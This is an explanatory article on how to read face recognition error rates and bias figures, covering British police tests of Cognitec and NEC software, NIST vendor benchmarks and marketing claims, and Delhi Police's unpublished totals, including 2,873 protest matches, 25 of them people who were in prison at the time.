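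One or two of the significant results could also be flukes, because the laboratory compared the groups in many ways and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. At a threshold of 40, for example, there was a 4.3% probability that a difference in TPIR by ethnicity as large as the one measured would arise by chance, so that result would not be significant after an adjustment. The difference in FPIR by ethnicity at the same threshold would still be significant, because the equivalent probability was below 0.1%. The FPIR was 10.2% for Black women and 0.24% for White women.

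The University of Cambridge's Chelmsford test, also at a threshold of 55, did find racial bias, according to Liberty Investigates. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), by the ICO, the data protection regulator, says that Essex Police paused its cameras after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks.

### What zero false alerts can show

At a threshold of 63 there were no false alerts, and the laboratory concluded that the FPIR did not vary between groups. But software with a low error rate can also get through 3,988 walks without a mistake. The usual way to find the highest plausible rate is to ask which FPIR would give zero false alerts only one time in 20:

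(1 − FPIR)^3,988 = 0.05, so FPIR ≈ 3 / 3,988 ≈ 0.075%

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1 in 1,300 with 180,000 images on the list, or 1 in 13,000 with 18,000 images. The laboratory's table gives "< 1 in 20,000" for the shorter list, which is a slightly lower limit than the data can support.

Even 0.075% is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the 3,988 walks were independent, but 401 people made about ten each. Someone who looks like a person on the list is likely to set off alerts repeatedly, as the woman with five alerts did, and someone who doesn't is unlikely to set off any. We therefore learn much less from ten walks by the same person than from one walk each by ten people.

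If we count people instead of walks, none of the 401 was falsely matched, but up to about 0.75% of the population could still be liable to false matches at this threshold. If the software matched such people on half of their walks, the FPIR would be about 0.37% with the test's list, or about 1 in 2,700 with a list of 18,000.

The limits are wider for a single group. The test included only 60 Black women, so up to about 5% of Black women could be liable to false matches. On the same assumption, their FPIR with 18,000 images could be as high as 1 in 400, more than twice the police limit. This worst case is probably far from the truth, since only one of the 60 women set off any false alerts at a threshold of 60, and she set off two. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer for everyone, and 63 is a much safer setting than 50, but the zero result does not show that the remaining risk is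 equal across groups.

### Retrospective searches: the Cognitec test

The largest differences came from a test of the software that police use to search the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. The software, FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5 from the German company Cognitec, dates from 2020. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec has updated it several times since, and the current version is 5.9.

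The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches that compared still photographs of the same 401 volunteers with about 180,000 custody images. When the volunteer was in the database and there was no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then applied a range of thresholds and ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database. The table shows how often those searches returned at least one wrong person.

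| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
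| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the differences by sex, ethnicity and age were all significant. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at some settings. That ratio comes from rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, but the 0.1% seems to come from a single White woman, so the ratio could easily have been 50 or 200. As the threshold falls, the ratio drops to 12 at 0.75 and about five at 0.70, while the gap in percentage points grows from about ten to 57. A force could therefore choose the setting that produces the most false matches for Black women and claim to have reduced the disparity.

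At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but a different disparity appeared. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers, and these differences were significant. Results differed between groups at all five thresholds.

A false match in these searches also puts a different person at risk, someone in the database who looks like the person in the photograph and becomes a possible suspect. The person in the photograph is unknown and may never learn of the search. Who gets falsely matched depends partly on whose pictures the police submit. The laboratory found that the choice of pictures could affect the mix of false candidates more than the software's bias did.

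The software's bias still shows when the laboratory weights the searches to match arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men make up 27% of the top-ranked false candidates but only about 7% of the arrests used in the weighting. Black women make up 9% of the false candidates and about 1% of those arrests, while White men make up 29% and 69%. The test database had equal numbers from each group, so the shares would be different with the real database.

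### Which threshold the police should use

The Home Office's *Summary* says that at the police's operational setting, the software would find the right person in over 99% of searches, and that "in a limited set of circumstances" it is more likely to include some groups incorrectly. The Home Office has refused to disclose this setting, but the 99% figure narrows it down. In the test, the TPIR exceeded 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, or with no threshold. At 0.8, the software returned a wrong person in one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database, and at lower thresholds it did so far more often. The circumstances are therefore not very limited if they include the setting the police use every day.

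The national database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so false matches should be more common there at any given threshold.

Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to the council's documents, forces said "a once effective tactic" had "returned results of limited benefit".

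Pete Fussey, who had observed the London trials, asked whether this meant face recognition was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights," he said. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, replied that the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm, according to DESIblitz. She added that the police had reissued their training and guidance.

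Some of the potential matches lost in the fall from 56% to 14% may have been wrong, so the fall doesn't measure how many correct matches the police lost. In the laboratory, even the strictest setting lost only about 8% of the correct matches. If police pictures were as good as the volunteers' photographs, nearly all the lost leads would have been false, and the forces would have had little reason to complain. But real pictures often come from security cameras and score lower, so some of the lost leads must have been correct. The published figures count only searches, so to decide whether the higher threshold was worth it, the police would need to count how many of the lost leads had identified the right person, separately for each group.

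The government took more than a year to make the findings public. According to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers knew of the bias in October 2024 and the final report arrived in April 2025. The Home Office published it that December. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had heard about the bias only the week before, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called disappointing.

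The Home Office has bought replacement software from the French company Idemia. In a similar laboratory test, the software found every volunteer and returned no false matches for any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. That is much better than Cognitec's software, which had misses or false matches at every threshold. But testing a few hundred volunteers can't rule out small differences between groups, and using good photographs shows little about how the software handles blurred ones.

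Until the new software is in use, the Home Office relies on people to catch the errors. A trained operator and then an investigator must check each match, and neither may treat it as evidence. By November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest after a search of the database. A year later, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and that some did too little checking before acting on one. Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures of several faces, kinds of image the laboratory had not tested.

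## The US government's vendor tests: what "99% accurate" and "ranked first" mean

Suppliers who advertise their face recognition as more than 99% accurate are usually quoting tests by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST searches galleries of up to 12 million people, so it can measure much smaller error rates than the British laboratory could by filming 401 volunteers. However, most of NIST's pictures are posed portraits, and each supplier can pick its best result from a long list.

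NIST ran these tests as the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023, when it split them in two. The part that deals with recognising people became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (NIST, *Face Technology Evaluations*).

### How NIST runs the tests

Any developer can enter NIST's tests for free. Most are companies, although NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) lists Imperial College London among the newcomers of early 2020. By March 2023 there were 341 submissions from 93 providers, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification* by the supplier Neurotechnology. Developers submit a prototype, which NIST runs on pictures the developers have never seen. This makes the results far more trustworthy than those from a company's own tests, but the prototype may differ from the product that a police force buys.

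NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (Grother and colleagues, 2018) mainly used 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people, along with smaller sets of webcam pictures, side views and press photographs. Later tests added visa photographs and pictures from immigration lanes and airport kiosks, where travellers often don't face the camera. NIST's results tables have a separate cell for each combination of search pictures, gallery and counting rule.

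### Searches with and without a threshold

NIST's main measure is the false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, which is one minus the TPIR. It depends on *N*, the number of people in the gallery, *R*, the number of candidates examined, and *T*, the threshold:

FNIR(*N*, *R*, *T*) = searches where the right person is not in the top *R* or scores below *T* / all searches for people who are in the gallery

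Suppose NIST runs 10,000 searches for people who are in the gallery. The software ranks the right person first in 9,990 of them, but in 30 of those the score is below the threshold. The miss rate is 0.1% if the right person only has to rank first, and 0.4% if the score must also meet the threshold.

NIST calls a search without a threshold (*T* = 0) "investigation". The software returns a fixed number of faces in order of likeness, and a person compares them with the search picture. NIST calls a search with a threshold "identification". Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) recommends the investigation measure for police work after a crime and the identification measure for uses such as aircraft boarding, where false matches must be rare and staff seldom step in.

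Without a threshold, as in the British test of retrospective searches, the software returns a full list even if the person is not in the gallery. If the list has eight places and the person is in the gallery once, at least seven of the eight are wrong. Detectives accept this because they want leads to check, but a first-rank accuracy of 99.9% does not measure false matches.

A first-place ranking also doesn't show how strong the match was. NIST (2019) reported that the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches of a database of 12 million people. But in at least 5% of images, the right match scored so low that a person would have had to judge it.

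### How the miss rate changes from cell to cell

The table shows published results for Idemia and some of its competitors. The Home Office has bought Idemia's software to search the Police National Database.

| Software | Search pictures | Gallery | FPIR limit | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, early algorithm | Mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.3% | 0.16% |
| Idemia, same algorithm | Border, against visa photographs | 1.6 million | 0.3% | 0.35% |
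| Idemia, 2021 | Border, against visa photographs | 1.6 million | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Idemia, 2023 | Mugshots | 12 million | Not stated | 0.12% |
| Keyless, 2025 | Webcam, against mugshots | 1.6 million | None | 0.07% |
| Several leading algorithms, 2025 | Profile, against mugshots | 1.6 million | None | About 5% |

The first two rows, reported by ID Tech, are for a single algorithm. Changing the pictures doubled its miss rate. The third row, from Biometric Update's *Idemia’s facial recognition accuracy confirmed as solution maintains top ranking*, has a stricter limit on false positives. A stricter limit raises the miss rate, but Idemia may also have changed its software.

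Of Idemia's four results, the 2023 one has the lowest miss rate even though its gallery is the largest, presumably because the software had improved. A larger gallery still makes identification harder. If the gallery grows from 1.6 million to 12 million people and the FPIR has to stay at 0.3%, an algorithm that follows the standard model can make only one false match in 4 billion comparisons, instead of one in 530 million. That requires a higher threshold, so the algorithm misses more people.

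The profile result comes from *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk by Brendan Klare of the American supplier ROC. The 95% first-rank accuracy on side views is great progress, as Klare says, but it means about 70 times as many misses as Keyless had with webcam pictures.

Old photographs cause more misses too. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that Cognitec's software ranked the right person first in 98.7% of searches with visa-style pictures, and was "over 97%" accurate when the two pictures were taken several years apart. It also gives miss rates of 0.10% to 0.15% for four other companies, but doesn't state which pictures or gallery they apply to, so readers can't compare them with other results.

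The 2023 figure comes from Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, which says that Idemia "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces". The 12 million is the number of people in the gallery, not the number of searches.

NIST's limit of 0.3% is higher than the British police guideline of 1 in 1,000, but the two can't be compared directly because NIST's gallery is much larger. Under the standard model, a threshold that gives 0.3% with a gallery of 1.6 million people would give about 1 in 30,000 with a police watchlist of 18,000.

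### Why some false positive rates do not grow with the gallery

In NIST's identification tables, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the same for every gallery because NIST adjusts the threshold for each one to produce that rate. With a fixed threshold, the rate would normally rise with gallery size.

Some algorithms avoid this by adjusting each score using the other scores from the same search. In a longer gallery, a stranger's closest lookalike will usually have a higher raw score, but so will the second closest and the tenth closest. If the software measures how far the top candidate stands out from the others, a stranger's best match will score about the same in a gallery of any size. A true match usually still stands out, though perhaps less clearly when there are many lookalikes.

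Other developers arrange the gallery as a network of similar faces and search only part of it. NIST notes that the FPIR can stay flat with these methods too. But the score for two pictures may then also depend on who else is in the gallery, which makes scores harder to interpret. NIST advises testing such software directly instead of predicting its behaviour from one-to-one comparisons.

### What Idemia and ROC came first in

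On 13 August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first "in most of the tested scenarios". It listed first places in all the mugshot identification tests, including the one with 12 million people, and in the test that matches border pictures with visa photographs. These tests use a threshold, so the claim covers false matches as well as misses. It is therefore stronger than a claim based only on how often the correct person is the top candidate.

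But the announcement gives no miss rate, FPIR or margin over the runner-up, and it does not name the scenarios that Idemia lost. It reports that errors in the visa-border test fell by more than 40% from the company's 2025 submission. If the miss rate had been 0.2%, a 40% cut would mean eight fewer misses per 10,000 searches. That would help a border agency that runs millions of searches, but a detective would hardly notice the difference.

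The gaps between companies can be just as small. Keyless came 11th in the webcam test with a miss rate of 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The ten entries above it must have had miss rates between zero and 0.07%. Klare also suspects that some of the remaining mugshot errors are labelling mistakes. If all the best algorithms contradict the label on the same pair of pictures, the label may be wrong.

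ROC (2025) announced in September 2025 that it was the leading American vendor. For gallery searches, it claimed to have ranked first among "Western" vendors at matching pictures from immigration lanes and airport kiosks against visa photographs of 1.6 million people. According to the caption to its chart, the ranking uses first-rank miss rates from investigative searches, meaning how often the correct person was not the top result. These searches applied no threshold, so the ranking ignores false matches.

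The word "Western" also excludes NEC, SenseTime and other strong Asian competitors. ROC does not give its world ranking for these searches. For one-to-one comparisons, it reports that it ranked first among Western vendors and third in the world. In identification, which does use a threshold, ROC claimed only second place among Western vendors, citing its results on profile photographs and its search speed.

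Six weeks earlier, Paravision (2025) had also claimed first place among vendors from the Americas and Europe, in both one-to-one comparisons and gallery searches with visa and border pictures. Both announcements could have been accurate. ROC's new algorithm may have overtaken Paravision's in the one-to-one test, and the two companies may have quoted different cells of the results table for gallery searches.

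Other suppliers choose their comparisons in similar ways. Neurotechnology described one result as in the "top 4%" of 341 submissions, which means about 13th place or better. Innovatrics compared its first-rank miss rates with those of "selected" vendors, though it did print the notice that NIST's results are not a government endorsement.

Even the full tables can mislead, because people take the default order as the overall ranking. Klare pointed out that NIST's one-to-one table by default sorts vendors by their results on only one of seven sets of pictures, which matches visa photos against border photos. One vendor was fifth in that order but had the second-lowest average error across all seven sets. Klare's employer competes in these rankings, but the point is easy to check.

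Ranking first in one test is also a poor guide to ranking in the others. In 2023 Idemia ranked first on 12 million mugshots, but CloudWalk ranked first on profile, visa-border and kiosk pictures, SenseTime on webcam pictures, and NEC on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. A police force that searches old custody photographs with stills from shop cameras would have had little reason to choose a vendor based on Idemia's result.

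### The Detroit police chief's 96%

In June 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, told a public meeting that if the police used face recognition software by itself, it would misidentify people about 96% of the time. He added that this would be against the department's policy and would leave 95% to 97% of cases unsolved. The 96% figure was an estimate from experience, not a test result.

It sounds impossible to square with vendors' claims of 99.9%, but the two figures describe different things. The vendors' figure includes only searches for people who are in the gallery, nearly always with good pictures. A detective doesn't know whether the suspect is in the database and often has only a blurred still. If *m* is the share of searches where the suspect is in the database, then

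share of searches with the right person first = *m* · (1 − FNIR(*N*, 1, 0))

With a first-rank miss rate of 0.1% and half the suspects in the database, the first candidate would be right 50% of the time. At that miss rate, Craig's 4% would mean that only 4% of suspects were in the database. But 40% could have been in it if the pictures were so bad that the software ranked the right person first in only one in ten searches for them. We can't tell from Craig's estimate which of these was closer to the truth in Detroit.

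The error rate can also depend on how many candidates each search returns. If every search returned 25 people with the right one at the top, someone could accurately call the tool 100% accurate, counting searches, or 96% wrong, counting candidates. Craig was probably counting whole investigations rather than candidates, since the remark was about unsolved cases.

Even so, a detective needs other evidence that the first person on the list is the right one before making an arrest.

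### Who gets falsely matched

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (December 2019) measured how error rates differ between groups. False positive rates often varied by a factor of ten to more than 100, while miss rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. The study included searches of galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million mugshots.

Small false match rates matter because each search compares a face with everyone in the gallery, as NIST pointed out to readers who had dismissed the rates as too small. Suppose a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million. About a fifth of searches for women who are not in the gallery would then produce a false match, compared with 0.8% for men. Women would get nearly all the false matches despite making up a fifth of the gallery.

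In NIST's December 2025 update, most leading algorithms still made more false matches for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young. Some developers had reduced these differences since 2019, and a few algorithms had fairly even rates across groups.

To compare groups, NIST uses good visa-style portraits to search the border photographs of about 350,000 people. It groups people by region of birth because it has no records of ethnicity. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women produce a false match, and applies that threshold to everyone. In one of its examples, the false match rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40% of searches. In another, the rate for West African women was 19 times as high. With one algorithm, every group's rate was within three times the East European rate.

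These ratios partly reflect the makeup of the gallery, which has about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 11,000 West African women. If we divide each group's rate by its size in the gallery, the East Asian ratio falls from 200 to about 60, and the West African ratio rises from 19 to about 50. A gallery with equal numbers from each group would therefore have shown similar problems for East Asian and West African women.

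For this reason, NIST warns that its false positive rates do not apply to other galleries. IDEMIA Public Security nevertheless told customers that its "top tier" fairness result meant they could be confident of complying with the most demanding AI regulations. The result is good evidence about the algorithm, but a customer with a different gallery and threshold could still see large differences between groups.

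Age can add to the differences. For one Innovatrics algorithm, the chance of a false match was about 1 in 16,000 between two Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 between two Nigerian women over 65. A threshold calibrated on young European men would produce far more false matches than expected if the police searched for older African women.

NIST suggests setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest FPIR. This protects that group from false matches, but the system also misses more people from every group.

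### From portraits to the street

NIST does not claim that its main tests predict how live cameras will perform. The 2018 report excluded video, human reviewers and complete live systems. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that the lowest error rates came from mugshots, where the person cooperates and an officer takes the picture, and that accuracy is worse in other settings.

The British results suggest how much worse face recognition does on film of moving people than on mugshots. In March 2025 an NEC algorithm had an error rate of 0.07% on NIST's mugshots, with 12 million people in the gallery. An older NEC product missed 11% of passes in the National Physical Laboratory's film of police deployments, more than 150 times that rate, even though its list had only 178,000 images. The newer software would surely do better on the film, but much of the gap must come from moving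 heads, poor angles and people blocking the view.

Critics in Tech Policy Press objected that NIST's pictures are "overly ideal" compared with real conditions. NIST accepts that it lacks some kinds of bad picture, but says the criticism applies mainly to misses. Underexposed pictures of dark skin, or tall people tilting their heads towards a low camera, can make the software miss more people in some groups. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent portraits, because developers have trained the software on too narrow a range of faces and have not trained it to equalise the rates. Bad pictures could make those differences larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm.

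This is a fair reply about bias, but it doesn't help a police force work out how many wanted people its cameras will miss.

NIST has tested video separately. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reports on 31 algorithms from 11 developers, including NEC, Corsight, Idemia and ROC. The table gives the lowest miss rate for each scene in the 2015 and 2024 tests, with thresholds that allowed the same number of false positives.

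| Scene | Gallery | Footage | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 minutes | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 hours | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 hours | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 hours | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 12 hours | 100 | 62% | 20% |

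These are very large improvements, and the 1% for a public space is far better than the 11% in the British film. But the public-space scene had only 80 actors, and the table shows whichever algorithm turned out to do best. The threshold also allowed one false positive per hour of footage. The Met recorded about one per 17 five-hour deployments in 2026, and matching that rate would probably require a stricter threshold and produce more misses.

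The false positive column shows counts because NIST did not know how many people appeared in the 2015 footage and so could not calculate an FPIR. South Wales Police had the same problem with the football final. For 2024, NIST added videos with a known number of people. In one set, filmed through long lenses, the best software could recognise cooperative people at 300 metres, but accuracy was much lower at 650 metres.

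NIST tests video only occasionally, and the rankings that vendors advertise come from its continuous tests of still pictures. Klare has urged NIST to add the video material to those tests, because accuracy on mugshots is close to its maximum while accuracy on difficult pictures is still improving quickly. For now, a police force that wants to know its own error rates has to measure them. NIST recommends an independent test before deployment, followed by bulk searches on the finished system with enough pictures to reveal rare errors.

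## Delhi, 2018 to 2026: "2%", "80%" and 2,873 matches without a denominator

In the British trials, people disagreed about which total to divide the errors by, but Delhi Police have published hardly any totals. Three numbers recur in writing about the force's face recognition, and none of them shows how often the software is right: an "accuracy" of 2% from 2018, an "accuracy" of 80% from 2022, and 2,873 people with criminal records whom the software matched at a protest in July 2026.

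### The 2% of 2018

The 2% comes from *Sadhan Haldar*, a Delhi High Court case about missing children. StartupTalky's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* reports that the police told the court in 2018 that their system was 2% accurate at tracing these children, and that officials admitted it often failed to tell boys from girls. The figure has since circulated without the underlying counts, so it could describe at least two very different results.

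Suppose the police search for 1,000 missing children, and 25 of them are living in care homes whose pictures the software can search. If it recognises 20 of them and returns nothing for the other 980 children, it has found 2% of the children without a wrong match. If it instead returns one match for each of the 1,000 children and only 20 are right, it has still found 2%, but 980 families might be told about a child who isn't theirs.

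The software's trouble telling boys from girls suggests that it did make bad matches. But even good software would probably have had a low success rate, because many missing children are not in a care home, and a child who disappeared at four looks different at nine. We can't tell from the 2% figure how much each of these causes contributed.

In April 2018 the Ministry of Women and Child Development told the High Court that, in a police trial, the software had recognised 2,930 missing children among about 45,000 children in care homes. That is 6.5% of the children in the homes, but it doesn't measure the share of missing children the police found or the share of matches that were correct.

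### From missing children to riot suspects

According to the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, tender documents for Delhi Police's face recognition systems give two purposes: matching missing people with unidentified people, and comparing suspects' photographs with criminal files. But critics often say that the police bought the software to trace missing children and later turned it on crowds. A petition now before the Supreme Court argues that the police used to describe it as a tool only for tracing missing people and identifying the dead, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026).

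After deadly riots in Delhi in 2020, the home minister, Amit Shah, told Parliament that face recognition had identified 1,922 perpetrators, or 73.3% of those arrested. This percentage measures how much the police relied on the software. It would have been the same if all 1,922 identifications had been wrong and the police had made the same arrests.

StartupTalky contrasts it with the results in court, where more than 80% of the riot cases heard so far have ended in acquittal or discharge. That share doesn't measure the software's error rate either, because witnesses changed their accounts, and a court can acquit someone whom the software matched correctly if the only evidence is that they were in a crowd. The officer who investigated the murder of Ratan Lal, a policeman, told the Indian news site The Wire that video enhancement and face recognition had "solved" the case. The Pulitzer Center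 reports that 27 of the 29 accused have since received bail and one has been discharged. This is a reason to doubt that the case was "solved", but bail doesn't show whether a match was right.

### Why 80 is not an accuracy rate

In August 2022 the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, obtained police records through two requests under the Right to Information Act. The Indian Express (2022), citing these records, reported that Delhi Police considered a match positive "if there was an accuracy rate of 80 per cent". The 80 is a threshold for the similarity score. The records did not give the share of matches that were correct, but a reader of the newspaper would reasonably conclude that it was four in five.

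A police officer made the same mistake in August 2025, telling a reporter that the software gives "a percentage score indicating the likelihood of a match" (The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*). The officer also said that the force's older software needed clear, high-quality pictures, while the new software could work with a partly visible face. If so, the 80% figure from 2022 may no longer apply, or may mean something different on the new system.

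Even in 2022, the 80% threshold was not a firm cut-off. The police told the foundation that they treated matches below 80% as "false positive" results that needed corroborating evidence. This misused the term, since a low-scoring match can still be correct. As the foundation pointed out, officers could still investigate people who scored below 80%, so the threshold only sorted leads into stronger and weaker ones.

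After videos appeared to show people shouting anti-Muslim slogans at a Delhi rally in 2021, the police used face recognition to look for them. Some officers told The Hindu that the software could at best narrow down the suspects a little.

### Amazon's 80% and the members of Congress

An American test shows how little a score of 80 means by itself. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, at its default threshold of 80% to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software matched 28 members with people in the arrest photographs, and every match was wrong.

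The ACLU was searching for people who were not in the database, so all 28 matches were bound to be wrong, however high their scores. A score of 80 therefore did not mean an 80% chance of being right, which would have made about 22 of the matches correct. Nor does the 100% false share of matches measure the quality of the software. The FPIR is more useful, at 28 in 535 searches, or 5.2%.

Eleven of the 28 were people of colour, who made up about a fifth of Congress. If the false matches had fallen on members at random, the chance of 11 or more would have been about 1.5%.

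Amazon replied that an 80% threshold was acceptable for recognising hot dogs, chairs or animals, but not for identifying people. It advised police to use at least 95%, and within days raised its recommendation to 99%. Amazon also ran its own test with a collection of about 850,000 faces and a 99% threshold, and reported no false matches with members of Congress.

That is a good answer to anyone who took the 28 matches as the best the software could do, but a weaker defence of the product, because the ACLU had used the setting that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave no miss rate for the 99% threshold, so a police force could not tell how many more suspects the software would miss at the stricter setting.

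The table compares the ACLU's result with the British laboratory test of Cognitec's software, which also included a threshold of 0.8.

| Software | Threshold | Pictures searched | FPIR | Comparisons per false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2018 | 80% | 25,000 | 5.2% | 480,000 |
| Cognitec | 0.80 | 180,000 | 2.7% | 6.7 million |
| Delhi Police | 80% | Conflicting accounts | Not published | Not published |

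Amazon's software made false matches about 14 times as often per comparison as Cognitec's at what looks like the same setting. Different faces and photographs may explain some of the gap. Nobody can tell whether Delhi's 80 was strict or loose without the missing entries in the last row.

### 2,873 people at Jantar Mantar

In July 2026 students protested at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, over alleged irregularities in NEET, the entrance exam for medical colleges. A movement called the Cockroach Janta Party led the protests. On 20 July the police blocked a march on Parliament, and clashes followed.

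The police then placed four face recognition units at the main entrances and exits. By 25 July they had reported identifying more than 2,500 people with criminal backgrounds, according to The Week (2026). In August they gave the Supreme Court a final figure of 2,873 for 20 to 26 July. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that 92 of these people had links to more than ten cases each.

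NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters* describes officers going through recorded security footage from 20 to 22 July, so the total may combine live alerts with later searches. These can have very different error rates because an officer searching recorded footage can choose the frames and may accept weaker matches. The police have not published separate figures for each.

The police did give the court some details of the records behind the matches. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* reports that 2,402 matches came from Crime Kundli, the force's own biometric database, and 471 from its dossiers. The police classed only 47 people as "history-sheeters", their term for habitual offenders they keep a running file on.

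NDTV's sources said that 989 of the 2,873 had serious records, for crimes such as murder, rape, kidnapping and robbery. The remaining 1,884 matches the figure that Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* gives for other offences. Yet the police told the court that their database covered only people accused of serious offences, and later sought permission to open a case against all 2,873 as people with serious criminal antecedents. Some of the 1,884 may well face grave charges. The police did not specify which of the 2,873 were convicts, awaiting trial or merely named in a case.

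### The missing totals

Nobody can calculate an FPIR for the protest, because the police have not published the number of faces the cameras scanned. The police stressed to the court that the system does not create or keep a profile of everyone present. Roy paraphrases them as saying that it captures only the faces of people already booked for an offence. That can't be literally true, since the software has to scan a face to check whether the person has a record. But it could count the faces without keeping any pictures, as London's system does.

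The size of the database is also uncertain. The News Minute's *Explained* collects several accounts: a senior officer spoke in 2025 of more than 20,000 known criminals, press reports that August gave about 300,000 records, and Biometric Update later gave about 350,000. If the database held 20,000 people, one in seven of them came to the same student protest within a week, which is very hard to believe. With 350,000, it would be about one in 120.

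A bigger database makes that turnout more plausible but also makes false matches more likely. If Delhi's software made false matches as often as Cognitec's did at 0.8, once in 6.7 million comparisons, then about one stranger in 20 would set off a false match against 350,000 pictures. At that rate, about 56,000 scans of people without a record would produce 2,873 false matches. The fixed cameras in Croydon scanned that many people in about 12 hours. Against 20,000 pictures, the same number of false matches would take about 960,000 scans.

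This is only an illustration, because Delhi's software may be much better or worse than Cognitec's. But it shows that the published total could come from a list that is mostly right or mostly wrong.

Who is in the database matters as much as how many people are in it. According to The News Minute, The Indian Express found in 2019 that the force ran its software on three sets of pictures: more than 150,000 history-sheeters, 2,000 terror suspects, and a collection of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" taken from footage of protests. People who have been to one protest are more likely than most to attend another. If the police still searched that third collection in 2026, the software would have correctly matched many people who had done nothing except demonstrate. The police say the database is limited to serious offences, which would rule this out, but they have not released its contents for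 anyone to check.

### Twenty-five people in prison

Three days after the Supreme Court let the police open a new case against the 2,873, several outlets reported that some of them had been in jail during the protest. Sankpal's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw* credits an investigation by The Indian Express with the discovery. According to Civilsdaily, a check of police, jail and court records for 205 of the people found that at least 25 were in the Tihar, Mandoli or Rohini prisons on the dates the system placed them at Jantar Mantar.

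| Accused of | People checked | In prison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 101 | 17 | 17% |
| Rape or sexual offences against children | 67 | 4 | 6% |
| Attempted murder | 37 | 4 | 11% |
| Total | 205 | 25 | 12% |

Prison records are an unusually good check on a match because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of faces, and outsiders can sometimes consult them without help from the officers who ran the cameras. In South Wales and London, officers classified many alerts as true or false only by comparing two pictures.

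It catches only some of the errors, though. If the software mistook a student for a murder suspect who was in Tihar, the register exposes the mistake. If it mistook the student for a suspect who was at home on bail, the register shows nothing wrong. The 12% is therefore a minimum for the 205 matches. How far the true figure lies above it depends on how many such people in the database are in prison at any one time. If a false match is equally likely to land on a prisoner's picture or a free person's, then

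share of matches that are false = share of matched people who were in prison / share of such people in the database who are in prison

If half of the people in the database who are accused of these crimes were in prison, 24% of the matches would be false. If a quarter were in prison, 49% would be false, and if one in eight were, nearly all would be. The police have not published the share in prison, so the check can't narrow the range.

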